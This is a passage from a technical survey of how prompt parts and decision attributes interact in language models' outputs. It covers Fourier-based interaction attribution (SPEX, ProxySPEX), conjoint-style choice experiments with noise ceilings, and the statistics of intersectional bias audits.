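F(never) = (1 + 1 − 2 − 4)/4 = −1
F(fails) = (1 − 1 + 2 − 4)/4 = −0.5
F(never, fails) = (1 + 1 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2

The pair has the largest coefficient. Because of the sign convention, a word's main effect is −2 times its own coefficient, which gives +2 for "never" and +1 for "fails". Someone who looked only at these averages would conclude that both words make a review more favourable, and Kang and colleagues report that standard one-word-at-a-time methods make this mistake. Adding each word alone to the blanked sentence is misleading in the other direction, because "never" shifts the score by −2 and "fails" by −3, which predicts a score of −4 for the full sentence instead of 4. Even the best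 additive fit to all four cases is off by 2 in each and explains only 24% of the variance.

### Sparsity, low degree and hierarchy

A prompt with 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, so nobody can estimate them all. Researchers rely on three properties that would make the task manageable. The output is *sparse* if only a few coefficients are large. It has *low degree* if each large one involves only a few parts. It is *hierarchical* if every large high-order coefficient comes with large coefficients for smaller subsets of the same parts.

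A rule can be extremely sparse without having low degree or a hierarchy. For example, a rule that depends on whether an odd number of ten particular words are present has only one coefficient apart from the constant, and that coefficient involves all ten words. A logical AND of three words has eight coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three, so it is perfectly hierarchical. We should therefore expect some hierarchy in any model that responds to complete phrases.

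Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, measured hierarchy in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each of the k largest coefficients, they took the subsets formed by removing one part from its set and calculated what share also had coefficients among the k largest. They then averaged these shares. For example, if the top four are the constant, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three score 1 and the pair scores ½, because {1} is in the top four and {3} is not. The average is 7/8. On both tasks, the average was above 80% for every k they tried.

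The scores from this measure are a little too high. The only smaller subset of a single word is the empty set, so every single-word term gets the maximum score as long as the constant is among the top coefficients. A stricter version, which requires every smaller subset to be on the list, gave lower values as k grew, but Butler and colleagues still interpreted them as strong support for hierarchy.

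### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

A prompt with 100 parts has about 79 million subsets of up to five parts, too many to check one by one. SPEX instead chooses masks so that the model's outputs mix the coefficients in a controlled way, then separates out the large ones.

It starts by drawing eight random sets of parts. Each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible selections from these sets gives one mask, which keeps the parts that belong to an odd number of the selected sets. The Fourier transform of the 256 outputs has only 256 numbers, far fewer than the 2ⁿ coefficients, so many coefficients collide and each number is the sum of those that do.

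SPEX deliberately adds many coefficients together in each sum. If the output is sparse, nearly all of them are close to zero, so a sum that contains just one large coefficient is approximately equal to it. When 100 large coefficients are spread at random over 256 sums, about two thirds of them are the only large coefficient in their sum. SPEX uses three independent draws, so a given large coefficient has only about a 3% chance of sharing a sum with another large one in all three.

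A sum gives the size of a coefficient but not the subset it belongs to. To find the subset, SPEX runs the same 256 masks again with certain parts switched from present to masked or from masked to present. This reverses the coefficient's sign if its subset contains an odd number of the switched parts. Otherwise the sign stays the same. For example, switching only "never" reverses the sign for the pair {never, fails}, but switching only "acting" does not.

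Switching one part at a time would identify any subset, but a prompt of 1,000 words would need 1,000 reruns. If the subset is small, switching about 50 well-chosen groups of parts is enough. Engineers solved an equivalent problem with error-correcting codes, which add check digits to a message so that the receiver can locate a few corrupted digits. SPEX uses one of these codes and treats the parts of the unknown subset as the corrupted digits. Kang and colleagues set the code to correct five errors, which must cover both the parts of the subset and any wrong signs caused by noise. The method can therefore tolerate two wrong signs when an interaction has three parts and none when it has five, and it can detect almost no interactions of more than five parts.

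Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in the other draws. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, and the process repeats until the decoder finds no more.

The number of masks is roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n. In the experiments it was 16,128 for prompts with 8–11 parts, 31,488 for 93–215 parts and 43,008 for 974–1,992 parts. A hundredfold increase in length takes about 2.7 times as many masks, assuming that the number of large coefficients does not grow with the prompt. If it did, more than 256 sums would be needed. For prompts with 14 parts or fewer, running every possible mask would take less computation.

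### Boosted trees instead of decoding

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt is too many for a large model. ProxySPEX replaces the designed masks with random ones and the decoder with *gradient-boosted trees*. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether "never" is present, and each path through them ends in a number. Boosting sums the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees learn to predict the model's output from the mask, and an exact formula then converts them into Fourier coefficients.

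The conversion works upwards from the ends of each tree. Suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails", and reproduces the four scores in the example. In the branch without "never", the scores are 1 and −2, so the constant is their average, −0.5, and the coefficient of "fails" is half their difference, 1.5. In the branch with "never", the scores are −1 and 4, so the constant is 1.5 and the coefficient is −2.5. Averaging the two branches gives F(∅) = 0.5 and F(fails) = −0.5, and halving the difference between them gives F(never) = −1 and F(never, fails) = 2. These are the same four values as before.

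Trees are suitable because of hierarchy. Each split in a tree is the one that most reduces its error, so the tree splits on "never" only if that word makes a difference on average. Later splits can then capture how the effect of "fails" depends on whether "never" is present. If two words interact but neither has a main effect, splitting on either one first doesn't reduce the error, so the tree is unlikely to find the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with an artificial function made of ten unrelated five-part terms, on which boosted trees did poorly.

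The experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, where n is the number of parts in the prompt. That is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 parts, and about 9,000 to 36,000 for 500. Doubling the length of the prompt therefore slightly more than doubles the number of runs. The formula is a rule of thumb, not a proven requirement, and it assumes that the number of large coefficients grows in proportion to n.

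Another limitation is that the coefficients describe the trees, which may differ from the language model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a successor to ProxySPEX that corrects for it by also estimating interactions in the trees' errors. The successor was more accurate than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but the correction helps mainly with short inputs. For interactions of order k in an input with n parts, the paper recommends the correction only when n is below 30 or when there are far more than nᵏ⁻¹ masks. For three-word interactions in a 300-word prompt, that means far more than 90,000 masks. Checking whether a high-order term comes from the model or from the trees therefore takes a very large number of masks in a long prompt.

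### How much interactions add to the prediction

Both papers score a fitted sum by its *faithfulness*, the share of the output's variance that the sum explains on new random masks. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified film reviews. The parts were words, and the output was the score of the positive class. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from the datasets HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the parts were sentences. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and the parts were words. For both datasets, the output was based on the log-probability of the model's original answer.

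| Task and length | Additive fit | SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 |

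Interactions matter in all three tasks, and pairs often accounted for most of the gain. In reviews of 32–63 words, a model with every pairwise term and no higher-order terms explained 90% of the variance, compared with 93% for SPEX. In HotpotQA prompts with 32–63 sentences, the pairwise model did slightly better than SPEX, at 59% compared with 57%. Higher orders added a lot only in the shortest HotpotQA prompts, where pairs explained 63%, adding triples raised this to 77%, and adding fourth-order terms raised it to 84%.

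The evidence for sparsity in long prompts is weaker than it appears. SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients in the shortest reviews and 82 in the longest, while the unexplained share of the variance rose from almost nothing to 29%. The count probably fell because SPEX could not detect many small terms in the long reviews, not because those reviews are simpler.

ProxySPEX reached the same faithfulness with about a tenth of the masks on film reviews and on a captioning task, where CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored captions. On those two tasks, about 200 coefficients were as faithful as all those extracted from the trees. Butler and colleagues also used HotpotQA and DROP, with small Llama models (8 billion parameters in the paper's main text, 3 billion for one named in its appendix). Across the four tasks, ProxySPEX was roughly 15 to 25% more faithful than an additive fit.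 With more masks, ProxySPEX kept improving while the additive fit levelled off. More data can't improve an additive fit if the variance it misses comes from interactions.

Additive models may still be good enough for ranking parts by importance, which takes much less information than predicting the result of every combination. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for arithmetic. An additive method with 300 runs did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500. However, ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage because it had a tenth of its original budget and searched only three layers.

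### Larger models and small changes of wording

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, applied masking to 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions short enough to run every mask, and recorded the log-odds of the right answer. Their expansion, unlike the Fourier one, consists of AND terms, which count only if all their words are present, and OR terms, which count if at least one is. With AND terms alone, the "never fails" example has a constant of 1, terms of −2 and −3 for the single words, and a term of +8 for the pair.

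The largest 3–5% of the terms nearly reproduced the outputs for all masks. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) likewise found, on 20 randomly chosen inputs, that most interactions in several language models were close to zero. But a small percentage can still be many terms. One of the questions, about which animal does not lay eggs, has 13 words including the options, and therefore 16,384 possible AND and OR terms. Three per cent of these is about 490, while an additive model has 14 parameters.

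Qin and colleagues then changed only the formatting around each question, such as capital letters and separators. When the change altered the model's answer, about half of the large interactions switched sign and at most 7% stayed similar. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the large interactions switched sign or changed by more than a factor of two.

Larger models were more stable, but even the best, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27 on a measure of instability that runs from 0 to 2. If two effects have the same sign, that score means one is about four and a half times the other. High-order interactions changed the most, and their stability improved little with model size. This may be partly because an AND term for k words is a signed sum of 2ᵏ outputs, so small changes in the outputs can accumulate. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier expansion partly to avoid this amplification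 of noise. Whatever the cause, a tester should not assume that interactions measured under one template hold under another.

Adding words instead of masking them keeps the prompt readable. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) inserted different sets of adjectives from a list of 100 into the instructions for multiple-choice questions and recorded whether five models answered correctly. A few adjectives accounted for most of the effect in every model. In GPT-4o mini, some pairs of adjectives strengthened, weakened or reversed each other's effects, while the smaller phi-3 responded more literally.

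The instruction's position in the prompt also mattered. The average effect of "academic" on GPT-4o mini's accuracy was −0.006 with the instruction at the start and +0.009 with it at the end. Both effects are smaller than one percentage point, so any single reversal could be noise. Marking each answer only as right or wrong may also have created some of the interactions, because any cut-off can do this.

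### From one prompt to an evaluation

Masking experiments show that parts of a prompt often interact in their effect on a language model's output, and that pairwise interactions can account for much of the interaction. Inferring from these experiments how an evaluator combines attributes is much harder, because each set of coefficients applies to only one prompt. Another applicant's loan application contains different words, so it has its own set of coefficients.

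The parts also differ from attributes, because a mask compares a word with its absence, whereas a tester usually compares one level of an attribute with another, such as "permanent" with "temporary". If a tester treats "never fails" as a single part, its presence raises the score in the example from 1 to 4, and the interaction between the two words becomes part of one main effect. Word-level masking therefore finds many interactions that just reflect the meanings of phrases. Two attributes that each take several words to express might combine additively even if the words within each one interact strongly.

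Masked text is also unlike anything a deployed model normally receives. Most current language models are trained to predict the next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models never learn to treat a padding token or a blank vector as missing information. Models trained to fill in masked tokens do learn this for their own mask token. With other models, some of the measured effect may be a reaction to the placeholder. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example, in which covering unimportant regions of a scan pushed a classifier towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. If several placeholders together disrupt a model more than the sum of their separate effects, the excess will be measured as an interaction.

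Random masks make the problem worse because they remove about half of the prompt. In a 500-word review, 95% of these masks keep between 228 and 272 words. The faithfulness scores therefore measure how well a fitted sum predicts the response to half-blank text. They contain almost no information about prompts that differ from the original by one or two words, which are the cases most evaluators care about.

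The choice of tasks probably also raises the measured share of interactions. Kang and colleagues chose datasets because they require a model to combine information, and in HotpotQA, one sentence is often useless without another. A loan decision might be much closer to additive. Outside the study of formatting, the models were also small, and even the models in that study were far weaker than the strongest models of 2026. These studies don't show whether interactions would be larger or smaller in an evaluation of a current system.

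Masking is more convincing as a way to find interactions to check with ordinary tests. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. The prompt warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain, since "you haven't yet stretched". GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a fourth-order interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" that pushed the model towards this wrong answer. This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

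Llama-3.2-3B answered the same problem correctly only 11.8% of the time. Masking indicated that many words in the final sentence, about stretching, made the right answer less likely. Deleting that sentence left a natural prompt and raised the model's accuracy to 20.8%.

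## How well additive models predict language models' choices

Masking explains one prompt at a time. To predict choices across many cases, researchers can run a conjoint experiment, in which a language model makes thousands of choices between randomly generated options. They then fit an additive model to some of the choices and test how well it predicts the rest.

Early experiments of this kind assumed additivity. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play US immigration officers in 10,000 choices between two applicants with nine attributes each. They fitted a logit model with a weight for each level of each attribute and no interactions. GPT-4 almost never chose an applicant who had once entered the country without authorisation. An additive model can represent a near-absolute rule like this by giving one attribute a weight larger than all the others combined,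 so the rule is not in itself evidence of an interaction.

### Choices between options with four graded attributes

Freedman and Toni (2026) checked the predictions in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* by having language models choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The options were drugs, public policies or software. The drugs, for example, were rated for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the one that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. In every problem, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so neither was obviously better overall.

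Freedman and Toni used 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing. Each problem came in four versions, combining two attribute orders with two ways of assigning the labels A and B. Each model answered every version three times, giving 4,800 answers for fitting and 1,200 for testing in each theme. They used four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each with and without thinking, for eight settings in total.

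For each setting and theme, they fitted

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

where d₁ is the number of steps by which A is ahead of B on the first attribute, from −2 to 2, and so on. If drug A is two steps ahead on efficacy, one step behind on safety and level on the rest, its log-odds are β₀ plus twice the efficacy weight minus the safety weight. The constant β₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option has the label A.

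These five parameters predicted 80.4% of the test answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding up the steps with equal weights predicted 69.2%, and counting the attributes on which each option is ahead predicted 63.4%. Accuracy ranged from 65% for the thinking version of Ministral-3-14B on software to 89% for the thinking version of GPT-5-mini on policy. In a separate six-attribute test about plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, the additive model predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, both in the non-thinking setting.

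The fitted weights also help identify which attributes drive the choices. Each language model had to name the attribute that mattered most to its decision, and this matched the attribute with the largest contribution in the fitted model only 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni took 314 test cases where the two differed and set one attribute to "medium" for both options. Neutralising the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice in 60% of cases, compared with 31% for the attribute the language model had named. An evaluator who wants to know which attributes affect a model's choices would therefore do better to fit weights than to ask the model.

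### Why the lookup table is a weak test for interactions

Freedman and Toni also tried two more flexible models. One is still additive but gives one-step and two-step advantages separate weights. The other is a lookup table with an entry for each combination of the four differences, so it can represent interactions between them. The last column below gives the average penalty for assigning low probability to the answers that occurred, so lower is better.

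| Model | Test answers predicted | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, equal steps | 80.4% | 1.207 |
| Additive, free steps | 80.5% | 1.195 |
| Lookup table | 80.6% | 1.204 |

The lookup table gets about 50 more answers right than the simplest model, out of 28,800, and its probabilities are slightly worse than those of the free-step model. But the table had little chance of finding interactions, so these results don't show that there are none worth modelling.

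One reason is that it is pulled towards the additive fit. If the model chose A in k of the n training answers for some combination, and the free-step model predicts a probability p₀, the table's entry is

(k + λp₀) / (n + λ)

Cross-validation picks λ from values between 0.5 and 100. A single training problem contributes only six answers to an entry. Suppose A won all six, the additive prediction was 0.6 and λ was 20. The entry would be (6 + 12)/26 = 0.69, much closer to the additive prediction than to the observed rate of 1. Since 0.6 and 0.69 both favor A, the predicted choice and the percentage in the table would not change.

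The lookup table also has little data for each pattern. If we count a pattern and its mirror image as one, there are 232 possible patterns of differences that involve a trade-off, so 400 problems provide fewer than two per pattern on average. If the problems were a uniform random sample, about one test problem in six would have a pattern that never appeared in training. For those problems, n is zero and the lookup table returns the additive prediction.

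The third problem, which more data would not fix, is that the table records the differences between the options but not their levels. Suppose a model values efficacy more in a drug that is also safe. In one problem, drug A has high efficacy and low safety, and drug B is medium on both. In another, A is medium on both, and B has low efficacy and high safety. A is one step ahead on efficacy and one step behind on safety in both problems, so they go into the same entry. But the interaction makes the model less likely to choose A in the first problem and less likely to choose B in the second. If we code the levels as −1, 0 and 1 and the interaction as their product, every problem has a partner like this and the effects on the log-odds cancel exactly, so the table can't be used to detect even the simplest kind of interaction between two attributes of the same option.

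A better test would add one term to each option's score for every pair of attributes. This would add only six parameters, and 4,800 answers would be more than enough to estimate them.

### How much of the remaining fifth is noise

If a language model picks A in 70% of its answers to the same question, no prediction can be right more than 70% of the time. The best score any predictor could reach given this inconsistency is called the *noise ceiling*. Without knowing it, we can't tell whether an additive model that scores 80% is missing a lot or almost nothing.

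For numerical outputs, running the same prompts twice gives an upper limit on predictive accuracy. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests whether open models can explain the behaviour of closed ones, treats each measurement as a reproducible signal plus independent noise. Under that assumption, the squared correlation between one run and any noise-free predictor is at most the correlation between two runs. In that paper, correcting for noise raised the median agreement between models from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explained almost none of the disagreement.

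The share of variance an additive model explains doesn't show how much a better model could explain. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) makes this point about people's response times in a content-moderation task. The main effects explained 6.6% of the variance in those times, but the rest could have been noise or interactions, because people judged each pair of posts only once.

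Freedman and Toni collected repeated answers to each problem, across four versions and three samples. Two answers to the same problem agreed 73.3% of the time. If a model gives its more common answer with probability s, two answers agree with probability s² + (1 − s)², which equals 0.733 when s is about 0.84. If s varies between problems, its average is lower. So a rule that uses only the attributes could predict at most about 84% of the answers, and the additive model predicted 80.4%.

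This suggests that most of the remaining fifth is inconsistency. Interactions and the additive model's other errors account for at most about four percentage points. The same calculation for the hospital problems gives ceilings of about 90% for GPT-5-mini and 92% for Qwen3-14B, leaving gaps of about 5 and 3.5 points respectively. These are averages, so they don't rule out rare interactions.

The inconsistency across the twelve answers to a problem comes from both random sampling and changes in the order of the attributes and options. The published agreement rate combines these two sources. Comparing repeated answers to the same version with answers to different versions would separate them. This matters because order effects are reproducible, so a tester who knows the order could predict them. They count as noise only if the predictive model leaves order out.

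Other tasks produce much less noise. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models each of 50 medical dilemmas ten times. For 11 of the models, all ten answers to the median dilemma were the same. When they reran the original dilemmas on three models, 3% of the decisions changed, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 98% on prediction accuracy.

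They also fitted an additive model in log-odds, with one weight for each of four values: autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm and justice. They did not test for interactions, which would be hard to detect with these dilemmas. Each dilemma is a different story, so a wrong prediction might come from an interaction or from a detail that the four values don't capture. The labels for which values each option promotes or violates are also uncertain. When other physicians labelled the options, they agreed with the original labels 70% of the time.

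### Measuring log-odds directly

Reading the log-odds of the two answers from the model's output avoids sampling noise altogether. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, did this with 16 open models that answered without a reasoning step. They combined each of four kinds of irrelevant detail, such as the names of animals in a list or the wording of an unrelated story, with each of three two-way questions, for a total of 12 settings. Each prompt had 10 to 20 positions, each with 6 to 200 possible fillings.

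For each language model and setting, researchers measured 12,000 random prompts and fitted an additive model with a coefficient for each filling in each position. On prompts left out of the fit, the share of the variance in log-odds that the additive model explained (R²) ranged from about 0.3 to 0.99, with a median of about 0.75. Many individually weak cues can therefore add up to a large shift in a language model's answer.

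With an R² of 0.75, the typical error is still half as large as the typical variation between prompts. Sampling noise can't explain this error, so it must come from interactions or from errors in the estimated coefficients. The largest setting has 200 fillings for each of ten positions, which gives about 2,000 coefficients. Fitting that many to 12,000 prompts by ordinary regression would increase the unexplained variance by about a fifth, for example from 20% to 24%. The other settings have at most about 200 coefficients, so estimation error should be negligible there, and most of what the additive model misses is probably due to interactions.

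In a smaller experiment, Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured the interactions exactly by running all 1,024 combinations of two fillings for each of ten positions. They repeated this with 16 random sets of fillings. In Qwen2.5-7B, main effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance on average. Pairwise terms brought the total to 96.8%, leaving 3.2% for all higher-order interactions. In Llama-3.1-8B, main effects and pairwise terms together accounted for 95.2%. The pattern was similar with 12 and 14 positions, and when the details were paraphrased sentences.

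This is the clearest measurement so far of how much an evaluator gains from modeling each order of interaction. An additive model with 11 parameters captures seven eighths of the variance, and adding 45 parameters for pairwise interactions captures three quarters of the rest. The fit is better than in the masking experiments by Kang and colleagues, but those experiments blanked out parts of the text and used tasks that require a model to combine information, which an irrelevant list does not.

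### Tests for specific interactions

Attributes that matter to a decision are more likely to interact. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, tested this with 12 models acting as travel assistants. In each trial, the model recommended one of five invented hotels with random values for seven attributes: guest rating, number of reviews, age of the latest review, whether management replies to reviews, chain membership, price and an environmental certificate. The request came from a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who care about sustainability. Each model made 3,024 choices in the main experiment.

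The researchers estimated that a rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised the probability of a recommendation by an average of 31.6 percentage points, and that a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. The certificate added 11.6 points, and replies from the management had no detectable effect.

Before collecting the data, they had also specified five interactions to test. The results supported four of them:

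- A high rating helped more when it was based on more reviews.
- Price mattered most to the family.
- The certificate mattered most to the couple.
- Chain membership was a disadvantage with the couple and made no difference to the business traveller.

They found no reliable evidence for the fifth, that a large number of reviews counts for less when the latest one is old.

Some of these differences are large. Measured against the effect of price, the certificate was worth $65 a night for the couple and $37 for the family. A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 was worth $153 for the business traveller and $98 for the family. A tester who measured the weights with one type of traveller and applied them to another would be wrong by a third or more.

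The interactions are small compared with the main effects, though. The test statistic was 178 for the interaction between rating and number of reviews, and 7,614 for rating alone. In a balanced experiment, these statistics are roughly proportional to the variance each effect explains, so this interaction explains only about 2% as much variance as rating does. It is also measured on the probability scale, and some of it could disappear on the log-odds scale.

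The experiment provides little evidence about interactions in general, because it tested only two of the 21 possible pairs of hotel attributes. Sampling noise was low. The researchers repeated 108 of the choices five times, and eight of the 11 models in this check gave the same answer to each choice every time. The other three gave their most common answer 81–93% of the time. Order effects differed more between models. A hotel's place in the list had almost no effect on most models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 percentage points.

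Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, compared an additive model with one that includes every interaction. Twenty language models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases and made 432,000 decisions. Each simulated juror gave a verdict with and without a statement from the defendant. An expert had scored the possible verdicts from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crimes. The outcome to be predicted was how far the statement lowered this score.

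The additive model had three terms: how emotional the statement was, how much remorse it expressed, and how well the defendant's background suited the juror. Background fit was the most consistent predictor, while emotion and remorse helped the defendant with some language models and hurt with others. Background fit is calculated by multiplying the juror's political leaning by a score for whether the defendant's background appeals more to liberals or to conservatives, so the most consistent term in the additive model is itself an interaction between a juror attribute and a defendant attribute. Whether a model counts as additive therefore depends on what its builder treats as an attribute.

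With all the interactions included, the interaction between emotion and remorse was statistically significant in eight of the 20 models, where chance would produce about one. It was positive in all eight, so emotional statements helped a defendant more if they were also remorseful. The three-way interaction was not significant in any model.

The separate coefficients for emotion and remorse, mostly negative once the interactions are in the model, don't support Wu's other conclusion that either one alone can backfire. With interactions in the model, the coefficient for emotion describes its effect when remorse is zero, but the remorse scale runs from 1 to 5. Suppose that each extra point of emotion changes the outcome by −0.1 + 0.1 × remorse. The coefficient for emotion is then −0.1, but its effect is zero at a remorse of 1 and positive above that, so emotion never hurts any defendant in the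 data.

Three other problems make the juror results suggestive rather than conclusive. A language model wrote the statements and an expert rated them afterwards, so emotion and remorse did not vary independently of the rest of the text. Twelve simulated jurors judged each statement, so their verdicts are less informative than verdicts on separate cases would be. The statement also left the verdict unchanged in 68–86% of decisions, depending on the model, and an outcome that rarely changes can create interactions of its own, as a cut-off can.

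Human choices can also be close to additive. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a survey to test all the interactions among three attributes of proposed AI regulations. People favoured safety goals slightly more when the government was in charge, but this interaction was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis and was small relative to the main effects.

### Comparing the results

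| Study | Attributes | Scale | Additive fit | Gain from interactions | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and Toni, three themes | 4, with three levels each | Choices | 80.4% correct | 0.2 points from the lookup table | About 84% |
| Freedman and Toni, hospital | 6 | Choices | 84.7% and 89.0% correct | Not tested | About 90% and 92% |
| Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 12 settings | 10–20 positions | Log-odds | Median R² about 0.75 | Not measured separately | No sampling noise |
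| Boix-Adsera and Tessler, all combinations (Qwen2.5-7B) | 10, with two levels each | Log-odds | 87.3% of variance | 9.5 points from pairs | No sampling noise |
| Baig and colleagues | 7, plus type of traveller | Probability | Average effects only | Four of five tested interactions supported | 81–100%, depending on the model |
| Wu | 3 | Change in severity | Coefficients only | Emotion × remorse significant in 8 of 20 models | Not measured |

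The percentages in the fourth column are not comparable. A correct prediction only has to be on the right side of 50%, while explaining variance in log-odds requires predicting the size of each shift. An additive model could explain all the variance in log-odds and still predict only 70% of choices, if the language model's answers are random enough. It could also predict nearly every choice and get the log-odds badly wrong, if most choice probabilities are far from 50%.

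With more than 30,000 choices, Baig and colleagues could detect statistically significant interactions that hardly affect the overall fit. A lookup table with only a few answers per entry can miss much larger interactions. Only the row for all combinations of ten irrelevant details measures additive effects and interactions in the same units, without sampling noise. Nobody has published an equally complete measurement for attributes like those in the hotel experiment, which are the kind evaluators care about.

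### Attributes that change each other's meaning

Results for irrelevant details might not carry over to real decisions, because the attributes of a real decision often affect each other's meaning. The name of one animal in a list doesn't change what another animal's name implies about the question, because neither implies anything. But a traveller should trust a rating more when it is based on more reviews, and a debt of $20,000 is a greater concern for an applicant who earns $25,000 than for one who earns $200,000. A drug's efficacy matters only if patients take it, so a model should give efficacy little weight when adherence is very poor.

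An additive model can have a high R² even when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a model scores drugs by multiplying efficacy by adherence, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. The effect of efficacy on the score then depends on adherence, and vice versa. But if all nine combinations are equally common, the best additive fit is efficacy + adherence − 1, which explains 75% of the variance, the same as the median in Boix-Adsera and Tessler's 12 settings. If the levels are 1, 2 and 3 instead, the best additive fit explains 92%.

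The additive fit is wrong in the cases where the dependence matters. With levels of 0, 1 and 2, it gives a highly effective drug that nobody takes a score of 1, the same as a drug that is average on both features. Their true scores are 0 and 1, respectively.

Freedman and Toni's additive model predicted 77.9% of the choices in the drug problems, the lowest of their three themes. Those choices may depend on the product of two of the attributes, efficacy and adherence, but other things could also explain the low figure, and the lookup table could not have detected such a product. Testing for it would take one extra term in each drug's score. Researchers can use subject knowledge to choose which pairs of attributes need such a term, as Baig and colleagues did when they decided in advance to test ratings together with the number of reviews.

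## Separating interaction from addition in discrimination audits

In a discrimination audit, the attributes are identities such as gender, religion and caste, and the auditor is often looking for an interaction between them. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term *intersectionality* in 1989 to describe the situation of people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. She wrote that their experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". In statistical terms, this means that identities interact. To show such an interaction, an auditor has to compare the combined group's effect with the sum of the separate effects.

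*On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera) gives the example of Parris v. Trinity College Dublin. Parris, a gay lecturer, wanted his partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme required staff to marry or enter a civil partnership before they turned 60, and Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until Parris was 64. The rule shut out people who were both older and gay, but not older heterosexual staff or younger gay staff. The EU's highest court rejected the claim in 2016 because it found no discrimination by age alone or by sexual orientation alone.

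### A rule that addition satisfies

Many audits of language models call a bias intersectional if the combined group fares worse than each of its identities does alone. But separate biases can meet this test just by adding together. If a loan model lowers the approval rate by 3 points for women and 4 points for Muslims, and the two effects add, Muslim women lose 7 points. That is more than either loss alone, so the bias counts as intersectional under this test.

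The same thing happens when the two effects concern different outcomes. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that estimates how anxious and how depressed a described person is. Relative to its estimates for a Hindu man, the model adds 3 points of anxiety if the person is a woman and 4 points of depression if the person is Muslim. If we plot anxiety against depression, with the Hindu man at the origin, a Muslim woman is at (3, 4). Her distance from the origin is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is greater than either 3 or 4, so the rule flags her even though the two effects don't interact.

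Whether the rule flags a group also depends on the direction of a real interaction. The table shows a 1.5-point interaction added in three ways. The last column is the distance minus the larger of the two separate shifts, and the rule flags a group when this number is positive.

| Case | Position of a Muslim woman | Distance | Excess over the larger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | (3, 4) | 5.0 | +1.0 |
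| Interaction in the direction of the sum | (3.9, 5.2) | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Interaction at a right angle to the sum | (1.8, 4.9) | 5.2 | +1.2 |
| "Muslim" lowers anxiety by 4 instead, and the interaction lowers it further | (−2.5, 0) | 2.5 | −1.5 |

An interaction at a right angle barely changes the excess. The rule also misses a real interaction when the separate effects point in opposite directions.

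Rahul and colleagues work out exactly when addition alone triggers the rule. Let u and v be the two shifts, with u at least as long as v. Without an interaction, the combined group is at u + v, and

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2 u · v

The rule flags the group whenever the right-hand side is positive, which it is unless the two shifts point in strongly opposing directions. For shifts of equal length, the rule flags every purely additive pair whose directions differ by less than 120 degrees.

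In *HINTER*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) use a rule that looks stricter. They swap two identity words in a text and call a bias "hidden" if both swaps together change the model's label but neither does alone. In one film review, GPT-3.5's label changed from negative to positive only when both "people" became "trans women" and "British" became "Pakistani". About 17% of the intersectional errors they found were hidden.

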